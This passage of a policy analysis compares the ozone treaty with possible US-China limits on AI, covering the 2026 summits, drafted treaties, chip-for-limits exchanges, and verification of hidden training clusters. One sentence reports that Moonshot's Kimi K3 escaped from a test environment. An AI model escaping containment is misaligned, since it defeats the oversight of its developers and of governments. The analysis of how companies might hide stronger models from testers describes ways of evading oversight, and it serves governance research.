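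Registration could help hide violations. The current rules allow a company to register a modest model for the public and keep a much stronger one for its own use. Chinese officials could then report truthfully that every public service had passed its tests. If another government accused the company of breaking a limit on development, Beijing could point to the registration, and the accuser would probably have no evidence as convincing as the air measurements that exposed illegal CFC-11 production.

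This objection is weaker for models that Chinese companies release with open weights, because foreigners can test those themselves. British officials ran their own hacking tests on Kimi K3.1 Pro after Moonshot released it, and needed no documents from the CAC. They would lose much of that ability if common limits stopped Chinese companies from releasing their best models. A company that offers a model only through its own service can see who is using it, and could give a suspected tester a weaker version. Governments that want China to restrict open weights would therefore need to ask for access to the unreleased models in the same agreement.

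## What China and the United States have asked for and agreed on AI

China and the United States discussed AI at three summits in 2026. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for serious incidents, but they did not agree to limit what any company develops or releases. China has published a long list of requests without saying which limits it would accept in return, and the main aim of the United States is to stay ahead of China.

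### China's requests

China set out its position in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. It calls for every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI, and for developing countries to get practical help and more say in the rules. It also calls for wider sharing of AI knowledge and open-source technology, and for United Nations talks on an international body to govern AI. It opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, which must mean American export controls.

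China has since followed up on parts of this. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, supported by the United States, on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. A year later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

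Chinese diplomats want the UN to be the main channel for AI rules. They said so at talks with the Biden administration in Geneva in 2024, according to an account on gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. They said so again in September 2026, when a reporter asked whether a dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told American visitors that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

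Some of these requests resemble the ones China made when it proposed an ozone fund in 1989.

| | Ozone, 1989 | AI, since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Help | A fund for developing countries' costs | Training and infrastructure for developing countries |
| Technology | Substitutes for CFCs, free of charge | Shared knowledge, open-source AI, no export controls |
| Rules | Rich countries should cut more | More say for developing countries, through the UN |
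| What China would do in return | Join a treaty that required cuts | Not stated |

The last row shows the most important difference. In 1989 China was setting its terms for joining an existing treaty, but in its AI documents it does not name a limit it would accept in return for what it asks for. It may be withholding that limit until serious bargaining starts.

China also asked for the ozone fund as a country that would receive money from it, whereas in AI it presents itself as a donor, offering free models and training. Most of its AI requests would therefore do little for DeepSeek or Moonshot. An end to export controls would help them directly, although China has turned away many of the chips that the United States was willing to sell.

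### The American position

The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, included a policy of countering Chinese influence in the bodies that set international rules. Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in September 2026 that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. In the late 1980s, by contrast, the United States was one of the strongest supporters of binding limits on CFCs.

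Trump's statements about the dangers of AI have changed from month to month. In mid-September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Later that month he publicly rejected guardrails while American and Chinese officials were discussing them (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). By early November he said he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). At the Shenzhen summit two weeks later, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

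Trump has consistently wanted to keep the American lead in AI. He might be interested in a limit that preserved that lead, but probably not in one that narrowed it, however dangerous he thinks AI is at the time.

Congress would be another obstacle to giving China terms like those it got in the ozone treaty, which treated it as a developing country. In 2023 the House of Representatives unanimously passed the "PRC Is Not a Developing Country Act", which would have told American diplomats to oppose that status for China in international bodies. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) traces this hostility to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that required rich countries, but not China, to cut emissions. American politicians objected that the American economy would suffer while China could burn coal without limit, and the United States never ratified the treaty.

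The Senate raised the same objection to the ozone treaty in 2022. When it approved the Kigali Amendment on HFCs, it told the State Department to propose removing China from the treaty's list of developing countries, where the members had put it in 1989. An AI treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president could make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but would still need Congress to approve any large payment, and the next president could abandon the agreement.

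China might not insist on special treatment. In September 2025 it said it would no longer seek such treatment in new negotiations at the World Trade Organization, though it still calls itself a developing country.

### The three summits of 2026

According to Stan, Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI at the first summit, in Beijing in May, but signed nothing on them. Four days after Trump left, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

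China and the United States held similar talks in Geneva in 2024, but these soon stalled. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to see them mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, which is how it had used climate talks, while the United States wanted to manage specific security risks. The CAC, which registers Chinese AI services, took part only as a supporting agency.

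The Washington summit in September produced the firmest commitments. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials had discussed AI alongside trade the weekend before. The Americans had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security. After Xi's visit, the two governments published separate texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The sentences on these commitments match almost word for word, which suggests that officials negotiated them.

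The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text calls it AI throughout.

Neither government has explained how the incident channel would work. The White House did not define an incident, and there is no public account of who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue he described included no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

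The Shenzhen summit on 19 November is harder to assess because the larger claims about it come from the American side. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

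AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described this second agreement in two ways in the same interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

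China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent described but much vaguer, and the account mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions.

| Summit | In both governments' texts | From one side only |
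|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Nothing signed on AI | A dialogue between governments (Chinese foreign ministry) |
| Washington, September | A dialogue; a channel for incidents | The name "super intelligence" (White House) |
| Shenzhen, November | Nothing on guardrails or military decisions | "Joint guardrails" (Trump); humans in military decisions (Bessent) |

The two governments can put such agreements in writing when they want to. After Joe Biden met Xi in November 2024, both governments published a statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covered much less than Bessent's version, but neither government could later deny agreeing to it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

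### What the agreements require of a developer

None of these agreements binds an AI developer. If a model escaped from a test environment, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 did in August, the September texts would not require its developer to tell Beijing. Beijing could decide that the escape was not an incident and not tell Washington. Even if Beijing did warn Washington, neither government would have to make the company change or withdraw the model.

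The military agreement, if Beijing confirms it, would apply to the two countries' armed forces. It might affect what they buy from AI companies, but it would not limit which models companies could train or publish.

Comparing test methods could lead to agreed limits. If American and Chinese institutes measured AI models' hacking ability in the same way, negotiators would have a number on which to base a limit. The ozone talks also began with an agreement that required no cuts, the Vienna Convention of 1985, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. But many governments already wanted a CFC treaty in 1985, whereas Kratsios has ruled out letting the AI dialogue grow into anything similar.

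Several specialists think U.S.-China talks on AI should stay narrow. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend exchanging technical advice on shared dangers such as cyberattacks, and leaving out export controls and open-source policy. A Chinese scholar quoted in *AI Safety in China* calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and suggests joint exercises and a common vocabulary for risks. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren argue that the two countries' talks on military encounters at sea show that a regular dialogue can last if it is narrow and useful to both.

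This is probably good advice for keeping the talks going, since disputes over chips could easily end them. But following it would also keep the talks away from common limits, since a deal on limits would probably involve chips, open weights or both.

### The rivalry problem

Governments bargaining over CFCs mostly asked whether a limit would leave them better off. On AI, China and the United States each also ask whether a limit would leave them worse off relative to the other, so either could refuse a limit that would benefit it.

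Suppose, with invented numbers, that a limit on AI would benefit each country by 5 points by making it safer. Each also expects that accepting the limit would mean giving up a 4-point gain on the other over the next few years. The Americans expect this gain because they have more compute, and the Chinese because they expect their own chips to improve.

| Value each country puts on a point | Benefit from safety | Value of the points given up | Net gain |
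|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | −3 |

In the last row, both countries refuse a limit that would make them both safer, because each expects to gain on the other without it. At least one of them must be wrong, but the talks can fail even if both are.

CFCs were close to the first row. There was some commercial rivalry, and European companies suspected that DuPont wanted limits because it was ahead on substitutes. But China's use of CFCs in refrigerators did not weaken the United States militarily, and China could give them up without becoming less secure. Each country could therefore judge the treaty mainly by its cost and how much ozone it saved.

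Officials' statements about AI suggest that both governments highly value their relative position. Bessent argues that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If safety depends on being ahead, a limit that lets China catch up makes the United States less safe, even if both countries obey it. Kratsios had already accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

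Xi's public position is more relaxed. He told Trump in September that the two countries had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, and should use their strengths rather than guard against each other (Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026)). We would expect this from the country that is behind, since it would gain more from sharing. Asia Times reports that some Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage. Even a sincere safety proposal is hard to make when each side suspects that the other's proposals are a way to get ahead.

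Rivalry also complicates side payments. American chips would strengthen the same Chinese labs that American officials are worried about, whereas the Multilateral Fund's payments to Chinese chemical plants did not threaten the donor countries.

The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals when they agreed in 1972 to limit their long-range missiles, but each could count the other's launchers by satellite. Nobody can yet count AI training runs that way, so a government that stopped at a limit would worry about whether the other had stopped too.

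Some limits would also affect the balance between the two countries less than others. Neither gains on the other when a criminal uses a Chinese model to attack a hospital, so they should agree more readily on a rule against publishing models that make such attacks easy than on a cap on training. But that rule would restrict Chinese developers more, because they publish more of their best models than American developers do.

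## Proposals to exchange chips, money or shared benefits for limits

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly proposed exchanging chips or money for limits on AI, and their September 2026 talks on AI left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought Trump and Xi were unlikely to reach a sweeping agreement to slow AI but might cooperate on its most dangerous risks.

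Researchers outside government have drafted more ambitious agreements. None is close to adoption, but they cover details the summit texts left out, such as what China would give up, what it would get, who would check compliance, and what would happen if it withdrew.

### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles of a treaty led by the United States and China. They believe superintelligence could cause human extinction and want to postpone its development, possibly for decades.

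The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developer reports the run in advance; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it |
| Over 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and V4-Pro about three times as many, so under the treaty neither Chinese nor American companies could train another model on that scale. Both could keep running their existing models. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the treaty's disadvantages, but a freeze would preserve that lead at first because the strongest existing models are American.

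China would have 120 days to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to move the chips to sites that inspectors can visit. Owners would keep their chips. China would also have to stop research into better ways of training general-purpose models. Such research has been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds a year, so if it continued, a fixed limit on computing would soon allow much stronger models.

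In return, China would share control of the system. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that coordinates inspections. China could also inspect American data centres. It could buy chips more easily, because the treaty would by default allow sales between members and block sales to outsiders. Sales of chipmaking machines would still need the consent of both council members, since a country could otherwise join, build up its factories and leave. China would receive no money and would help pay for the system.

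A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking machines. If it then worked towards superintelligence, other members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

These exit terms are the least convincing part of the draft. A government that leaves because it thinks its survival is at stake will probably not surrender its chips first, and few leaders would bomb data centres in a country with nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty even though sanctions followed. They mention stronger options, including switches that let each country permanently shut off the other's chips, and placing data centres in third countries, which could seize the equipment if a member left.

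### Chip exports that depend on safeguards

The Secure Chips Agreement is closer to a straightforward trade. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024; posted publicly in July 2025) bases it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members may not export nuclear material to countries that fail to comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A similar agency for AI would set safeguards for the largest training runs, and members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that the agency had certified.

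To qualify to buy more advanced chips, China would have to regulate its frontier developers to the agency's standard and keep track of its advanced chips. If it broke the rules or left, members would stop selling to it, but could resume sales once it complied. The ozone treaty's trade ban offered outsiders a similar way to regain access.

Belfield expects a cut-off to hurt because advanced chips are hard to stockpile. A company that stops buying falls behind within a few years, or even months, as better chips come out. The plan would start with a registry of chips, which could work with reports from only six companies, and then add random audits. Later chips would have built-in security features. One would check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply, which takes longer from further away. Another would make the chip slow down or stop unless it kept receiving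 a signed certificate.

Belfield doubted that China would take part and thought an agency made up of American allies more likely, because of US-Chinese rivalry, China's objections to export controls and fears of Chinese espionage. Belfield still argued that the agreement would treat China better than the current controls, because it would give China a way to regain access to American chips. But China has since kept out most of the H200 chips that the United States was willing to sell, which suggests that the Chinese government values the right to buy American chips less than Belfield assumed.

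### An agreement with a planned end

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines when such limits should loosen and how a country could leave. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a cap on training compute like the one Scher and colleagues propose. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it. Those conditions would have to address AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the signatories could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end.

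Under Finke's proposal, China would give up training above the cap. In return, it would get the same restraint from the United States and a date to reconsider, but no chips or money. Finke relies on other researchers' proposals for verifying compliance, and assumes that no country could switch off another's chips, so a country's main reason to comply would be its reputation.

Signatories could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The circumstance Finke has in mind is that a country outside the agreement starts building a data centre large enough to catch up. The fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, so signatories would have roughly enough time to respond. A longer notice period would give the remaining members more warning, but it might tempt a worried government to cheat instead of leaving openly.

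No country has ever withdrawn from the ozone treaty, which allows withdrawal only after four years and with a year's notice. Other treaties that Finke reviews did worse at keeping members. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and has twice begun to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement. Countries have probably stayed in the ozone treaty more because substitutes exist than because of its exit clause. A country that has replaced its CFCs gains little by going back to them, whereas an AI developer could gain a great deal by resuming a large training run.

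Finke's agreement would have to rely on fear of AI. The paper assumes that governments would take the danger about as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s. If they did, each might accept limits in return for the other's restraint, without payment, but neither government behaves that way today.

### Chips for Peace and shared benefits

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI, and keep advanced chips and dangerous models from non-members. The shared benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation. Other members and experts from a central organisation would check each member's compliance, and a member that broke the rules could lose access to frontier chips and models.

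China's role in the plan is unclear. O'Keefe intends the benefits mainly for countries that would otherwise gain little from AI, especially poorer ones, and presents them partly as an alternative to Chinese development aid. If China joined, it might have to contribute to the programme rather than receive benefits. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join, but warns that China's absence would seriously weaken the plan if China succeeds in making its own advanced chips.

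China might also be the country asking for limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company builds a system that can do almost any remote job, and China threatens war if development continues. The two governments agree to let China check that American development is going slowly. Most of the inspections are in the United States, which has most of the chips. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

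| Proposal | What China gives | What China gets | Who checks | If China leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs, some research, secrecy about its chips | A veto, inspections in the US, easier chip purchases | A technical body; American and Chinese inspectors | 12 months' notice; surrenders chips; risks sanctions or force |
| Belfield | Certified regulation of frontier training | The right to buy advanced chips | An international AI agency | No more chips |
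| Finke | Training above a cap | The same restraint from others; a review after five years | Left to other proposals | Four months' notice; a worse reputation |
| O'Keefe | Safety regulation; controls on exports to outsiders | Chips and models; perhaps other benefits | A central organisation and other members | Loses access to chips and models |

### Cash, chips and access

Cash worked for CFCs partly because the sums were small. The $150 million that the Multilateral Fund paid to close China's CFC production would buy about 6,000 H200 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each. Alibaba's capital spending in the six months to September 2026 was more than 100 times that $150 million. A cash payment large enough to influence China's AI industry would therefore have to be many billions of dollars, and China's leading developers can already raise money at home. Cash might still cover some costs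 of an agreement, such as inspectors or monitoring equipment.

Chips are worth more to Chinese companies because they are scarce. The United States could offer permission to buy chips rather than giving them away. That permission would be valuable in itself and would cost taxpayers nothing.

But chips can add to the activity that an agreement is meant to limit. The Fund paid for CFC production to stop, whereas a Chinese lab that received chips as a reward could use them to train its next model. At half their top speed for 8-bit numbers, 6,000 H200s could complete 10²⁴ operations, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow, in about two days.

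One solution is to supply chips that are good for running models but poor for training them. Training depends more than running does on fast connections between chips, so inspectors could require slow cables. This would be less effective against reinforcement learning, because much of it consists of running the model on practice tasks. Companies could also rearrange their training to suit slow connections, as DeepSeek partly did with the H800.

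Access to models or hosted compute is easier to withdraw. O'Keefe's list of possible benefits includes cheap access to frontier models, help adapting them to local needs, and computing capacity reserved for running them.

However, a country that lost access would keep what it had learned, and an official supply of American models would make distillation easier. Offering only the previous generation of models would reduce this risk but be worth less to Chinese developers, who are less than a year behind.

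| | Cash | Chips | Models or hosted compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Chinese labs | Low, as they can raise money | High while chips are scarce | High for compute, lower for old models |
| Effect on the limited activity | Small | Can increase it directly | Depends on what the provider allows |
| What the donor can stop | The next payment | The next shipment | All further use |
| What China keeps if it leaves | The money | The chips | Copied answers and any models it has trained |

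O'Keefe warns against letting a country leave an agreement and keep the shared compute and models. Hosted compute meets that test best of the three options, although Beijing may object to depending on it.

### An example with instalments

How donors deliver chips can matter as much as how many they promise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has been promised chips worth 20 and would gain 8 by leaving the agreement and training without limits. If the donors deliver all the chips at once, the state keeps them whether it stays or leaves. It still gains 8 by leaving, so the chips do nothing to deter it.

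Now suppose that the donors deliver chips worth 5 each year for four years.

| When the state leaves | Value received | Value forfeited | Gain from leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first instalment | 5 | 15 | 8 | Stay |
| After the second | 10 | 10 | 8 | Stay |
| After the third | 15 | 5 | 8 | Leave |
| After the fourth | 20 | 0 | 8 | Leave |

If the state left after the first instalment, it would forfeit 15 to gain 8, so it stays. After the third, it would forfeit only 5, less than it would gain by leaving. The CFC agreement also ended with a last payment, but by then China had dismantled its plants and had substitutes to sell. An AI agreement without a similar end point would need new instalments for as long as the limits lasted.

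The chips already delivered could also make leaving more attractive. If each instalment raised the gain from leaving by 2, the gain would be 10 after the first and 12 after the second. The state would then leave a year earlier, because the 12 it would gain is more than the 10 it would forfeit.

Domestic chips also weaken the arrangement by reducing what the state would lose by leaving. Suppose the state could replace 60 percent of the value of each instalment with chips made at home. If it left after the first instalment, it would then lose 6 instead of 15, less than the 8 it would gain. With these numbers, the threat fails from the start once domestic chips can replace a little under half of the imported value.

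### Finding training that leaves no trace in the air

The proposals depend on finding the chips and then checking what they are used for, because AI training, unlike illegal CFC-11 production, leaves no trace in the air.

Checking is easier at a site that China has declared. Inspectors could count the chips, install cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that passes between a cluster and the outside world, which would give inspectors raw evidence of what the chips had been used for. The method does not cover undeclared chips.

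Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find very large data centres fairly easily, but are less sure about small ones. The table combines their judgements with the time hidden chips would need, using their assumption that H100s run at half speed with 8-bit numbers.

| Hidden H100s | How easy to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to match V4-Pro's training |
|---|---|---|---|
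| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 1 day |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 11 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 4 months |
| 100 | May be quite difficult | 4 months | 3 years |
| 16 | Allowed without monitoring | 2 years | 19 years |

The row for 1,000 chips is the most worrying, because nobody knows whether inspectors would find a cluster of that size, and it could exceed the proposed limit in less than two weeks. Better training methods would make this worse. If the computing needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, after two years 100 hidden chips could do in about two weeks what would take them four months today.

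*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals for enforcing AI agreements. Six would use satellites to look for hidden sites, five would monitor electricity use, and five would protect whistleblowers. The proposals largely repeat the same approach with small variations, so their overlap does not show that it would work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research. Research can be even harder to detect because a few people with ordinary computers might make an important discovery.

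Whistleblowers may be the best substitute for air measurements. Campaigners identified many users of CFC-11 by talking to people in the trade, and a secret AI project would need engineers, builders and suppliers who might also talk. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but a Chinese engineer who reported a military project would still take an enormous risk.

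If someone reported a hidden cluster, the treaty would allow a challenge inspection within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But both council members would have to approve it, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. A refusal would look suspicious, but the accuser still wouldn't know what was inside.

### Published weights

No agreement could recall model weights that a developer has already published, and Scher and colleagues accept that people would keep using them. Their proposal would limit further training of such models to 10²³ operations, with monitoring starting at 10²².

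That would prevent major improvements but miss some dangerous changes. The House report put the cost of stripping one Zhipu model's safeguards at $4,400. If all of that money went on chips rented for $2 an hour, it would pay for about 8 × 10²¹ operations under the same assumptions as before, which is below the level at which monitoring would begin.

The limit on undeclared clusters might do more to control the largest open models. It covers memory as well as speed, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total. At 4 bits per parameter, Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take up 1,400 gigabytes, so holding the whole model in the chips' memory would require a declared site. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max would just fit within the limit at 1,200 gigabytes, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash would need only 276. Developers keep making smaller models more capable, so this protection would not last.

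A limit on publication would therefore have to apply before release, when Chinese officials can still stop a company. Payments could also depend on keeping to the limit. If a developer published a forbidden model, the donors could withhold the next instalment, but they could not get the model back.

### Objections to paying China

Giving China chips in exchange for limits could strengthen the country Washington most wants to stay ahead of. Even if Chinese labs kept to a limit on training, more chips would let them serve more customers and run more AI agents, and China's armed forces might use some of the capacity.

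Supporters of an exchange can reply that the agreement would restrict what China did with the chips, and that an unrestricted Chinese lab may be more dangerous than a better-equipped one under inspection. Donors could also offer hosted compute, which they could monitor and cut off. These are good reasons to begin with hosted compute and to ship chips only once inspections work. The military objection partly remains, because a government that allowed foreign inspectors into commercial data centres would still want to keep them out of military ones.

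Another objection is that neither side could trust the other's promises. Chinese officials have watched Washington reverse its policy on chip sales several times, and American officials doubt that Beijing would report its own violations. Small exchanges reduce this problem because each side risks little at each step. China might declare one group of data centres, receive a year's access to compute, and declare more the next year if the access continued. Scher and colleagues also suggest reaching their treaty in stages, starting with joint declarations and information exchanges.

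Hardware could make some promises harder to break. A chip that needs regular permission from both governments would stop working if either withdrew its consent. But each government would worry that the other, or hackers, might shut down its computers during a crisis. Scher and colleagues, citing an earlier study, estimated that ideal security features for chips would take two to five years to develop, and they had seen little progress. Data centres in third countries could start sooner, since Chinese companies already rent compute in South-East Asia, but both sides would put pressure on the host governments.

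One objection to offering American chips is that the offer will be worth less each year as China becomes more self-sufficient. In 2024 Belfield reported that most assessments put a Chinese supply chain for advanced chips years, if not decades, away. Chinese developers have since begun to train and run large models on domestic chips.

However, China is still far from making enough chips, so access to foreign chips could remain valuable for several years. This is an argument for making an offer soon, but it also gives Beijing a reason to wait if it expects to bargain from a stronger position later.

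Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. But if throttling means withholding chips, the threat depends on China being short of them, as does an offer to supply them, and China's chipmakers are working to end that shortage.
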